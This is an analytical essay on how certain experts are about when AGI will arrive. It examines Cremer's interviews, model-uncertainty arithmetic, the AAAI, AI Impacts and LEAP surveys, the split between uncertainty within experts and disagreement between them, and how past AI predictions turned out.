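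Past trends do not settle the question, because the same curve can support opposite predictions. AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), a report from a long-running study based at Stanford, cites OpenAI's calculation that the computation in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. An enthusiast could see this as a sign of much more to come, but the report calls such growth unsupportable. At that pace, computation would grow about elevenfold a year and more than 100,000-fold in five years, so the trend could not last. Yet AI kept improving, so someone who correctly predicted the end of the trend could still have been badly wrong about what AI would do next.

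The early part of a curve is also weak evidence of where it will end. Suppose that the length of task AI can complete is now one working week, and that it follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve with a ceiling of ten weeks. The growth rate on such a curve falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been reached, so at one week it is still 90% of its initial value. If the doubling time began at 3.6 months, it would now be 4.0 months. Nobody could reliably detect that difference from exponential growth in data as noisy as METR's, although the logistic curve flattens out at ten weeks and an exponential curve would pass a working year in under two years.

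### What Cremer's interviewees said

The most careful study of why experts disagree is Carla Zoe Cremer's *Deep limitations* (2021). Between 2019 and early 2020 she interviewed 25 people for 30 to 60 minutes each about the limits of deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks and underlies current approaches. Fifteen worked in machine learning or elsewhere in computer science. The rest were philosophers, cognitive psychologists, mathematicians, computational neuroscientists and an engineer. She asked, for example, what deep learning would never be able to do, and why nobody could yet automate the discussion section of a scientific paper.

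Cremer's target was a form of HLMI that is easier to reach than the one in the AI Impacts surveys. Her version has to perform like an average adult on tests of the cognitive abilities that economically relevant tasks require, whatever it costs to run. She pointed out that no such tests existed for algorithms.

Her interviewees named 40 limitations. All of them thought deep learning was useful, but they disagreed about how many of these limitations were real obstacles and how hard those would be to overcome. Optimists thought more data and computation might produce new skills, and that all the basic insights might already have been found. Pessimists thought essential ideas were missing and expected the easy successes to run out soon.

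Cremer's interviewees rarely took a definitive stance, and mostly differed in how likely they thought each possibility was. They were much more cautious than Brockman or LeCun have been in public, but Cremer chose them for the variety of their arguments, so we can't infer how common such caution was among experts in general. Some were blunter. One said that people who expected the successes to continue had "blind faith unsupported by facts". Another, an optimist, said that existing techniques would "certainly" work given as much computation as evolution had used, though that much computation may never be available.

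Both optimists and pessimists believed that their own view better accounted for the uncertainties in the study of intelligence. Telling experts to be humble may therefore achieve very little, because each will think the advice is meant for the other side.

### The five open questions, then and now

Cremer looked for issues that optimists and pessimists cited to support opposite conclusions, and found five. The interviews took place before OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, so we can now ask which side later evidence supports.

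One disputed question was **abstraction**, or whether neural networks grasp what different cases have in common or only surface patterns. DeepMind's *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* gives an example that favoured the pessimists, in which even the best systems of the time could fail to count squares if they had been trained only to count triangles. Nautilus' *Same or Different* (2021) describes similar trouble with the concepts "same" and "different", which small children learn. On the optimistic side, Danny Lange, then head of AI at the software company Unity, said in a 2020 debate with Marcus, published by MIT Technology Review, that a suitable network with enough data learns abstractions that people cannot interpret.

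Later evidence has favored the optimists. It is hard to see how a system could solve research-level mathematics without some kind of abstraction, and the Othello network shows that a model can represent something its training data never displayed. It is less clear that these abstractions resemble ours. *Do Deep Neural Networks Have Brain-like Representations*, a review, finds only weak evidence that brains and AI systems converge on the same representations, and much disagreement about how to measure this. A machine may not need human abstractions to match human work, but if its abstractions differ from ours, it may fail in ways we would not think to check for.

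The two sides were partly talking about different things when they disagreed about **generalisation**. Optimists were impressed that trained networks did well on test examples they had not seen. Pessimists replied that such examples usually come from the same source as the training data, and that a network needs a lot of extra data for each new kind of case. The jump in scores on ARC-AGI-3 supports the optimists, since a system has to work out unfamiliar rules as it plays, while the taxi network that did badly when streets were closed supports the pessimists. The question has also become harder to test, because models now train on so much text that outsiders often can't tell whether a problem is new to a model.

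The third issue, **causal models**, is whether deep learning can build a compact explanation of why things happen, and whether it needs to. In *Deep Learning* (2018), Marcus repeated his complaint from five years earlier that these techniques lack ways of representing causal relationships, such as those between diseases and symptoms, and would probably struggle with abstract ideas like "sibling". An optimist can answer that a network must learn something about causes to predict well, or that good predictions are enough for most purposes.

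Today's language models discuss siblings and symptoms fluently, so the testable part of the complaint now looks wrong. But a model could do this by learning what people have written about causes, without being able to work out new ones. The taxi network is a reason for caution here too, because it gave excellent directions from a map that made no sense.

Later systems have advanced most in **planning**. Cremer asked whether complex enough environments would lead networks to develop long-term, hierarchical planning by themselves. Pessimists doubted it because reinforcement learning usually discounts distant rewards. If each step multiplies a reward's value by 0.99, a reward a thousand steps away counts for about 0.004% of its full value, so training gives the system little incentive to plan that far ahead. Optimists answered that better training material could make up for much of this. *Environments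 as a bottleneck in AGI development* suggests, for example, that developers might label the good reasoning in the text used to train GPT-3.

Since then, agents have gone from short exercises to tasks that take people about a working week. *On Computation and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds theoretical and experimental support. It proves that systems allowed more computation can solve longer tasks that systems with less cannot. In its experiments on 31 tasks, a small network that could take more computing steps when needed coped better with longer versions than ordinary networks with up to five times as many parameters. None of this shows that planning will keep improving until it can span a human career, and Naam's data on real work inside OpenAI are a reason to doubt it.

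Finally, there was **intervention**. A system that only observes can learn that a barometer falls before a storm, but it helps to push the needle down and see whether it rains to find out that the barometer doesn't cause the storm. Pessimists could say that AI would have to learn by acting in the real world, where experiments are slow and mistakes can do damage. Optimists could say that simulations would be enough, or that the written record already contains the results of countless experiments by people. Agents now intervene constantly in software, where they run a program, read the error message and try again. Robots have made much less progress, at least according to LeCun. So deep learning systems can learn by intervening, but we still don't know how much intervention outside a computer AGI would require.

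On all five issues, the evidence has moved towards the optimists. A pessimist who was certain in 2020 made a serious mistake, and anyone who was uncertain then should be less uncertain now. Repeating "nobody knows" just as strongly every year, whatever the results, would be a mistake.

But the list of limitations also shows how little the experts could say about the order of events. *Canaries in Technology Mines* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2020) briefly defines 34 limitations that 25 experts had named. Models have largely mastered some of the listed abilities, including grammar, reading comprehension and answering questions about images, but remain weak at learning continuously and learning efficiently from small amounts of data. Another listed ability is finding a good measure of success for a complex task, and models failed at something close to this when METR had them design evaluations.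 The list also includes conscious perception, although nobody has a test for it and many experts would deny that AGI needs it.

Cremer and Whittlestone also mapped which abilities might unlock others. They did this without a panel of experts and called the result preliminary. They picked out two abilities as early warning signs. The first was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and reuse it in new settings. In late 2025, when models had improved enormously at much else, Karpathy still listed poor memory among the main defects of AI agents. The second was a symbol-like way of representing the world, which Cremer and Whittlestone thought would lead to grammar and mathematical reasoning. Models have since acquired both skills, but experts still disagree about whether something symbol-like developed inside the networks or was never necessary.

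### What model uncertainty does to extreme probabilities

One of Cremer's more optimistic interviewees argued for wide uncertainty without relying on any particular fact about AI. The interviewee said that there are several accounts of how AI progress works, and that some of them imply a 50% chance of HLMI within ten years. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% must be more than 99% sure that many of those accounts are wrong, which the interviewee called "insufficient model uncertainty".

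The arithmetic is simple. Let *w* be the weight a person gives to an account on which the chance is 50%, meaning the probability that this account is the right one. Let *r* be the chance of HLMI if it is wrong. The overall probability is then

P = 0.5*w* + (1 − *w*)*r*

Since *r* cannot be below zero, P is at least 0.5*w*. A person who gives the account a weight of 10% has to put the chance of HLMI at 5% or more, however unlikely HLMI is on every other account. A person who puts the chance at 0.1% can give the account a weight of at most 0.2%, or 1 in 500.

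A view that a person considers unlikely can therefore contribute nearly all of the probability they give to an outcome. Suppose a sceptic is 90% sure of a view on which the chance is 0.1%, and gives the other 10% to the view on which it is 50%. The overall chance is about 5.1%, and the view the sceptic favours contributes less than a tenth of a percentage point. More evidence for details within that view would hardly change the total, which depends mainly on how sure the sceptic is that the whole view is right.

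The same argument limits confidence in success. If the view that current approaches have a 50% chance of failing deserves a weight of 10%, nobody should be more than 95% confident that those approaches will succeed. An optimist who is 99% confident can give that view a weight of at most 2%. That looks too low, because LeCun, Sutton and Marcus have all made serious arguments that current approaches lack something essential.

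### An essay that puts AGI by 2032 below 1 in 1,000

A forum essay from late 2025 is a good test of the argument because its writer gives a probability and reasons for it. The writer puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000, and perhaps below 1 in 10,000. By the arithmetic above, someone who accepts the 1 in 10,000 figure can give a weight of at most 1 in 5,000 to an account on which the chance is 50%.

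The central claim is that general intelligence means learning quickly from little experience, and that AI learns extremely slowly. For example, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II by imitating human games and then practising against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Even if a human professional needed 23 years of play, a very generous assumption, AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much. Some top players also suspected that its win rate levelled off because opponents who met it repeatedly learned how to beat it, while it had stopped learning.

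The writer then gives five reasons why scaling cannot make up for slow learning. The first is a physical limit. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated that scaling up the reinforcement learning of LLMs by as much again as developers already had would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. The second is that AI cannot learn from video in the way it learns from text. The third is that most human skills leave few records to train on, as with psychotherapy sessions, which are private. The fourth is that many jobs keep changing, so a worker has to adapt from very little data. The last is that LLMs generalise too poorly even where data are plentiful, and the writer asks why trillions of words of their output include no example of a correct and novel idea in any scientific field.

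These are good reasons to doubt that AGI will arrive by 2032, but they don't come close to supporting a probability of 1 in 1,000. The last reason no longer holds, because AI systems have now produced new, correct results in mathematics. Ord's calculation rules out one route, more reinforcement learning of the same kind, but has little bearing on more efficient methods.

Five independent reasons could justify an extreme probability. If each had a 90% chance of ruling out AGI by 2032, the chance that all five fail would be 1 in 100,000. But these reasons overlap heavily, because most of them assume that AI will keep learning about as inefficiently as it does now. If there is a 5% chance that this assumption is wrong, and a 20% chance of AGI by 2032 if it is, that possibility alone puts the chance of AGI by 2032 at 1%, ten times the writer's upper figure.

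The essay's number also fits badly with a passage in which the writer grants that the missing knowledge might come soon or might take much longer than 100 years, and asks "Who knows?" If we really had no idea, and treated every year of the next thousand as equally likely, the chance of AGI within the seven years to the end of 2032 would be 0.7%. To get 0.1%, we would have to spread the possibilities evenly over 7,000 years.

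The writer anticipates some of this and says that any urge to give a more cautious number comes only from a wish to follow the herd. We shouldn't move a forecast just to fit in, but model uncertainty is a reason for caution even if the writer defers to no one. A person with five plausible arguments about an unsolved scientific problem is surely wrong more than once in 500 times.

The writer has a better defence in the definition of AGI. If AGI must learn as fast and see as well as a person, and adapt to any change in its surroundings, the account that gives a 50% chance for 2032 deserves less weight. A probability of a few per cent might then be reasonable, but that is still far more than 1 in 1,000.

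### Objections to wide uncertainty

The obvious objection to the interviewee's argument is that we should give an account weight only if we have a reason to believe it, and its mere existence isn't one. If somebody invented an account on which AGI arrives next week, or one on which physics forbids it, and demanded that we give each a 1% probability, we should refuse. And if supporters split an account into ten versions, the ten together deserve no more weight than the original did.

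This objection is correct, and it shows that the interviewee's remark was incomplete. But the account on which scaling succeeds deserves some credence, because its predictions about loss were successful, it offers a mechanism, and many people who know the systems well believe it. The sceptics' account also deserves some credence, because the sceptics correctly identified what is hard for networks. It is hard to say whether either account deserves 20% or 60%, but we would need very strong evidence against one to give it 0.2%.

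Another objection is that wide uncertainty is itself a claim about the world. "Nobody knows" does not imply a particular probability, and two seemingly honest ways of expressing ignorance can give answers that differ tenfold. Suppose we know only that AGI will take between 1 and 100 years. If we treat every year as equally likely, the chance that it arrives within four years is 3%. If we treat every doubling of the waiting time as equally likely, so that 1 to 2 years is as probable as 32 to 64, the chance is 30%.

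*AI timelines and theoretical understanding of deep learning* argued that experts understand too little for us to trust their forecasts, and was sceptical that AGI would come within 50 years. Commenters replied that if nobody understands deep learning well enough to say that AGI will arrive within 50 years, nobody understands it well enough to say that it won't. A forecast of more than 50 years is therefore not a neutral default. The writer then conceded having no clear idea whether AI had covered 5%, 0.5% or 0.05% of the distance since the 1950s, and called the justification for putting the probability of AGI within 50 years below 50% "very weak". That position is much more defensible than the original post's, and it is just as compatible with a probability of 60%.

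Model uncertainty is a good reason to reject extreme probabilities, but it doesn't help decide between 20% and 70%, so someone who prefers wide uncertainty still has to defend a particular set of probabilities.

### Sutskever's five to twenty years

Experts can admit ignorance and make a forecast in the same conversation. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, did so in a late 2025 interview with Patel. He said the discussion was difficult because it concerned "systems that don't exist, that we don't know how to build". He also said that AI was back in an "age of research", in which people need new ideas as well as more computation. Yet he expected AI that learns like a human, and then becomes superhuman, in five to twenty years. His company's website opens with the claim that superintelligence is within reach.

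These statements can be consistent. A doctor may not know how to cure a disease and still think a cure is likely within twenty years, given how fast the field is moving. Sutskever's range is also fairly wide, with an upper end four times its lower end, but he did not say how sure he was that the true date lies inside it. If he was 95% sure, he was claiming to know roughly how long it takes to have ideas that nobody has published, whereas 50% would allow a lot of room for error.

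Patel asked how machines might come to learn as people do. Sutskever first gave the example of a teenage driver, who can sense how well the drive is going without a teacher's verdict. When Patel asked again, Sutskever said that he had many opinions on the question but could not discuss them freely. He may well have a promising idea, and commercial secrecy is a normal reason for not sharing it. But outsiders cannot tell whether his range of five to twenty years rests on such an idea or on a general feeling about the field, and they cannot check why the range should not be, say, ten to sixty.

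## How certain experts are when surveyed

Most people hear about AGI from a few prominent experts, such as Brockman, LeCun and Marcus. Surveys of thousands of less famous researchers let us check whether these experts' confidence is typical. Most of the surveys asked what researchers expect and only indirectly how sure they are, so the results need careful reading.

### The AAAI survey

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people (AAAI, 2025). Of these, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students. The most quoted result is that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

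Journalists tended to overstate this result. Fortune (2025) presented it as majority backing for LeCun's flat rejection of scaling. Live Science replaced "unlikely" with "dead end" in its headline, *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, and narrowed "current AI approaches" to LLMs in the article. A respondent who chose "unlikely" could have disagreed with both versions.

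"Unlikely" can mean anything from just under 50% to almost zero. If 76 researchers in a hundred put the chance of success at 40% and the other 24 put it at 60%, the average is about 45%, and hardly anyone is confident. If the 76 put it at 2% instead, the average drops to about 16%, and three quarters of the field nearly agrees with LeCun. The 76% figure would be the same in both cases because it counts "unlikely" and "very unlikely" together.

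Another question in the same survey hints at the split. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the report chapter chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, says that 79% of respondents rejected the statement that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches reality, with 47% disagreeing and 32% strongly disagreeing. If the AGI answers were divided in the same proportions, which is only a guess, about 31% of respondents would have said "very unlikely". LeCun's degree of confidence would then be a minority position, even though most respondents leaned his way.

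It is also unclear how many people the 76% represents. Respondents chose which themes to answer questions on, and 55% chose reasoning, 36% the perception of AI and 31% robots and other embodied AI. If the AGI theme attracted a share in that range, between about 150 and 260 people answered. Even with 150, the margin of error from chance alone would be about seven percentage points, too small to erase the majority. Self-selection, which Brooks's chapter warns about, is a bigger worry. People who choose to answer questions about AGI may be unusually hostile to the idea or unusually keen on it, and we don't know which.

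The answers on reasoning may explain why so many respondents doubted scaling. AAAI asked what minimum share of symbolic techniques, the explicit rules and logic that Marcus favours, human-level reasoning would require. Nearly 62% of those who answered said at least half. People who believe this will doubt that scaling neural networks is enough, but they can still expect AGI fairly soon if they think researchers will combine the two approaches. The 76% therefore reflects doubt about scaling, not a view on when AGI will arrive. It also predates the results of 2025 and 2026, which may have changed some minds.

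Respondents may also have had different ideas of what AGI means. According to The Decoder, the report acknowledges that AGI has no formal definition and no agreed test. Francesca Rossi, who led the work, said much the same to Brodsky in *Beyond big models*, an article for IBM.

In autumn 2023, Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, canvassed 231 experts and analysts on whether there would be scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved. 49% called it unlikely, 45% called it likely, and only 6% chose "don't know". The 6% is a poor measure of how many felt unsure, because the other answers included "somewhat likely" and "somewhat unlikely", which someone who put the probability at 55% or 45% could sensibly choose.

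### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has asked researchers for probabilities since 2016, in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). It invites people who have published at leading AI conferences, which makes it harder for activists or enthusiasts to flood the sample. AI Impacts also checked the 2023 survey for participation bias and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all the questions are identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so new wording cannot explain changes in the answers to those questions.

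The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to beat human workers at every *task*. Some respondents are instead asked about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions are about what will be feasible, not whether anyone will actually replace the workers. The table gives the years by which respondents collectively saw a 50% chance of each.

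| Survey | Respondents | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI), they can do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, but respondents put it 77 years later in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

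AI Impacts randomly assigned the two questions to different people, so no individual necessarily contradicted herself. But with samples this large, the two groups should hold much the same views, and each would presumably have answered as the other did if given the other's question.

The effect also appears when we compare answers for the same year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, puts the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 50%. For the occupations question, the chance was 10% by 2037 and did not reach 50% until 2116, so it was probably still below 20% by 2047. The change in wording cut the probability by more than half, though it should, if anything, have raised it.

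Several explanations are possible. The word "task" may bring to mind items on a checklist, while "occupation" suggests surgeons and head teachers, whose work involves judgement and trust. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents also had to think about particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated, and this may have made the obstacles more vivid. Some may have been thinking about adoption after all. If any of these is right, respondents had no settled date in mind and worked one out when asked, so their answer depended on what the question made them think of.

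Other changes in wording also affect the answers, but less. AI Impacts gives some respondents a probability and asks for the year, and does the reverse for others. A person with a definite view should give consistent answers either way, but respondents who are given years tend to make later forecasts. Sarma and colleagues list such framing effects as a weakness of expert surveys in general.

Suppose a researcher says she is 90% sure that HLMI will arrive between 2035 and 2055, but would have said 2080 if the question had been about occupations. The wording of the question changes her answer by more than the twenty years her range covers, so the range is too narrow. She could discover this without new evidence about AI by asking herself the question in two or three ways before answering.

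The survey's odd wording may partly explain the problem, since people who speak in public can choose their own terms. Brockman may have a much firmer idea of what he means by AGI than a respondent who first sees the definition of HLMI in a questionnaire. But his remark about "vibe" doesn't suggest that the problem goes away outside surveys.

### How much the answers move

The HLMI date barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then came 13 years closer in a single year. The date for occupations moved even more, by 48 years. ChatGPT appeared between the last two surveys, and it is rational to revise forecasts after important news. But such a large revision shows that the earlier date was unreliable as a firm prediction. A respondent who had been nearly certain in 2022 that HLMI was at least forty years away could not have justified moving to 2047 after one year's news.

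Since different people answered each time, some of the change could come from a different mix of respondents. A 2019 survey avoided this problem by re-surveying some of the people who had answered in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that this group's 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was small and the change was not statistically significant. The survey's forecasts for several near-term milestones had moved earlier. Researchers can consistently expect the next steps sooner and the last ones later than they did before, for example if progress has shown them how much is still missing. We would also expect this pattern if the distant date was mostly guesswork. Researchers surveyed for the first time in 2019 held views similar to those of the 2016 respondents, and the aggregate date was 2060.

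Stable averages can also hide large differences between people. In 2016, respondents with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI in about 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America expected it in about 74. Both groups had published at the same conferences and could read the same papers, so at least some of these dates probably reflect respondents' backgrounds more than the state of the research.

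We can't tell from the ESPAI figures alone how certain the individual researchers were. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers and then averages the probabilities for each year. In 2023 the resulting forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A group of very uncertain people could produce a curve like this, but so could a group of very certain people who disagreed with each other. If half of them were sure that HLMI would arrive in 2030 and the other half were sure of 2070, the average would stay at 50% for the forty years in between, although nobody in the group thought the chance was close to 50%.

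### What researchers think their colleagues believe

Researchers can also be wrong about what their own field thinks. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports a survey of people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that produced LLMs. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of controversial statements, then estimated what share of their colleagues would agree.

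One statement was that scaled-up versions of existing techniques, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. Respondents guessed that 47% of the field would agree, but only 17% did. By contrast, they underestimated support for older ideas, such as the importance of linguistic structure.

The survey shows that insiders can misread the opinion of their own field by thirty percentage points, presumably because they judge it from the papers, talks and posts that get attention. Outsiders have even less evidence of what the field thinks. Sceptics may be in the majority without knowing it, and enthusiasts may believe in a consensus that doesn't exist. The survey took place in 2022, so it doesn't measure how popular faith in scaling is today, and it doesn't show that the majority was right.

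The same respondents were close to evenly divided on AGI itself. 57% agreed that recent research had taken the field significantly closer to AGI, and 58% that AGI should be an important concern for NLP researchers. The organisers left AGI undefined, since any definition would have put some people off. The word alone seems to have put some off anyway, as 23% of respondents accepted that AI might plausibly bring revolutionary change to society this century but denied that AGI should be an important concern. Treating them as sceptics about AI because of their answer on AGI would seriously misrepresent their views.

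### The LEAP panel

The best recent evidence on how certain experts are comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025. LEAP asks the same panel new questions about once a month and repeats some of them later. For comparison, it also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. More than half of these experts therefore don't build AI or study it as computer scientists, which matters if one thinks that only technical knowledge counts.

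*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the LEAP panel's spring 2026 forecast for AGI. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that job's economically useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

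The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. It passes 50% some time in the late 2050s. These figures are rough, since the medians may come from different people, but someone with these estimates would be fairly confident that AGI will come and very unsure when.

The panel's dates are much later than Brockman's confident forecast of AGI by about spring 2028. The median panelist must give AGI by that date a probability well under 20%. Brockman's definition of AGI is somewhat easier to meet, but hardly by enough to explain the difference. LeCun's forecast that superior intelligence will not arrive within three years fits the panel's dates quite well. LEAP's question doesn't cover his stronger claim, that LLMs are the wrong path, because any method would count.

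The superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median date of 2047. They could be making the same mistakes as the experts, particularly if both groups read the same commentary. Still, the superforecasters have a record of good calibration, and they didn't find the experts' dates wildly off or see a reason to be much more certain.

LEAP also shows how much the same people changed their minds. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, but about a quarter of participants moved by more than a full level in those nine months, 15% upwards and 11% downwards. Many of these shifts cancelled out, so the average made opinion look more stable than it was. As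 in Cremer's interviews, experts without a public position to defend appear to hold their views rather loosely.

### Forecasting what the panel will say

LEAP's AGI question has panelists forecast when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Nobody has an objective test for AGI, and a panel vote at least settles the question. But panelists must then forecast the panel's opinion as well as AGI itself. Someone who thinks that AGI will exist in 2045, but that half the panel will deny it until 2055, should answer 2055. The question also runs until 2100, so it depends on a panel whose current members will mostly be dead by then.

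An earlier LEAP question had a more serious problem. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match in 2030. The institute first reported the answers as the probabilities that experts gave to each scenario. Critics pointed out that panelists had not been asked for probabilities, and the institute changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid".

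The difference matters because two experts could both answer 23% without being equally certain about the future of AI. One is sure that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of her colleagues to exaggerate it and choose "rapid". The other sees a 23% chance of progress so rapid that everyone will choose "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody will. The critics also thought that even the "slow" scenario described something close to AGI. If they are right, a panelist who expected much less had no suitable option.

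These questions also rely on experts to predict each other's opinions, which the NLP researchers did badly. LEAP's panelists have some advantage because they can read the results of earlier waves. But the AGI forecast would be more informative if the institute also asked each panelist when she expects AI to meet the definition.

### Uncertainty within experts and disagreement between them

To find out whether a group's wide forecast comes from open minds or from conflicting certainties, we need to separate the two. Statisticians measure spread by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The standard deviation is its square root. If every expert gives a full range of dates, and we give each of them equal weight, the variance of the combined forecast splits exactly into two parts:

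total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their mean dates

The first part is uncertainty *within* experts and the second is disagreement *between* them.

Two experts might use the same definition of AGI but forecast different dates. Suppose the first expert's forecast has a mean of 2030 and a standard deviation of 3 years, and the second's has a mean of 2060 and a standard deviation of 10 years. Their variances are 9 and 100, which average 54.5. Each mean is 15 years from the overall mean of 2045, so the variance between the experts is 15², or 225. About four fifths of the total variance of 279.5 comes from disagreement between the experts, and the rest comes from the uncertainty each expert reports.

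If their forecasts follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, an 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the mean. The first expert's range runs from about 2026 to 2034, and the second's from about 2047 to 2073. The ranges don't overlap, so whenever AGI arrives, at most one of them can contain the date. Each expert claims an 80% chance of being right, but their average chance can't exceed 50%.

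If two experts are each 80% sure of when AGI will arrive, and their ranges don't overlap, a bookmaker who knows nothing about AI could make a guaranteed profit by betting against both. Each expert should be willing to risk $80 to win $20 on her range. If AGI arrives inside one of the ranges, the bookmaker pays one expert $20 and collects $80 from the other. If it arrives outside both, he collects $160.

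We can't tell from this which expert is overprecise. One could have excellent reasons for her range, and the other could be entirely at fault. A single miss wouldn't prove poor calibration either. But if pairs of experts in a field regularly gave ranges that didn't overlap, at least half of those ranges would miss, when only a fifth should. The field would then have to contain a lot of overprecision.

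At least one real expert has given a narrower range than the first expert in the example. Hassabis estimated 2030, plus or minus a year, although he did not say how sure he was.

Experts can disagree without ruling out each other's forecasts. Suppose two experts forecast when AGI will arrive, with mean dates of 2040 and 2060 and a standard deviation of 10 years each. Their individual uncertainty and their disagreement would each account for half of the total variance. Their 80% ranges would run from about 2027 to 2053 and from about 2047 to 2073. Both ranges could contain the true date, but only if AGI arrived in the roughly six years where they overlap.

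Both experts admit to a good deal of uncertainty, but perhaps still not enough. In this example, their combined forecast has a standard deviation of about 14 years, compared with 10 years for each expert alone. If each thought the other just as likely to be right, both would have to widen their ranges by about 40%. An expert who thinks she knows better than the other can refuse to widen hers, but both experts may think they know better.

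The calculation needs a mean date from everyone, which a person who thinks AGI may never arrive cannot give. It also squares the distances, so a few people with very late dates can make the disagreement look much larger. With an equal split in a large panel, some members could still be as certain as Brockman or LeCun, because their colleagues' wide ranges could offset their own narrow ones.

Disagreement over a yes-or-no question can look worse than it is. In 2025 LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% and another quarter at about 30%.

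We can split the variance here too, because a forecast with probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). If one expert says 81% and another says 30%, the variance within their forecasts averages 0.18 and the variance between them is 0.065. Nearly three quarters of the total is uncertainty that the experts themselves express. They disagree strongly about the odds, but the first still allows a 19% chance that the event won't happen, and the second a 30% chance that it will.

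## How expert predictions about AI have turned out

Some predictions about AI are now old enough to check. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Both sounded confident, though neither gave a probability. Simon's deadline passed in 1985 without machines reaching the level he predicted.

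Their best-known critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In a 1965 report for RAND he compared AI research to alchemy, and he later argued that intelligence rests on bodily skills and common sense that nobody can write down as rules. He was right that Simon's schedule was hopeless. He also scorned the chess programs of the day, and one beat him in 1967. Dreyfus was mainly attacking programs built from hand-written rules, so his success against Simon only partly supports today's sceptics, who are criticising networks that learn.

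In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the predictors put it 15 to 25 years ahead, and the predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern. The experts contradicted each other, and their dates were much like those of non-experts. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a similar tendency, Platt's Law, named after Charles Platt's observation that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about thirty years away. A forecast of that length can still interest an audience, and the forecaster will probably have retired before the date arrives.

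### Confident claims from the past ten years

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton was partly right about the technology, since software reads some kinds of scan very well, and he has since said that he was thinking only of image analysis and spoke too broadly. But he was wrong about the job, and students who took his advice would have given up a good career.

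Confident sceptics have made similar mistakes. In January 2022 LeCun told Lex Fridman that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would therefore never learn it. GPT-4 answered such questions correctly little more than a year later. LeCun could reply that describing a push is not the same as understanding one, or that his own example had by then put the explanation into writing. But he had said "never" about something that could be tested.

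Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. He didn't say whose code he meant, so whether he was right depends on which programmers are counted. That autumn he said the 90% figure was true inside Anthropic and at some companies it works with, but it was clearly not yet true of programmers in general.

Statements like these are easy to find, and so are others that make either camp look good. People also tend to remember predictions that failed badly or succeeded against the odds. A fair test requires forecasts collected in advance, preferably with probabilities.

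### The milestones in the AI Impacts surveys

The 2016 AI Impacts survey also asked researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones narrower than HLMI, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Alexander graded the answers in 2023, though he calls the grading hard and subjective. By his count, the median forecast was too early for six milestones and too late for six others. The researchers expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023, and it did. Only one milestone, beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the range they were 90% sure of, because AI had still not reached it.

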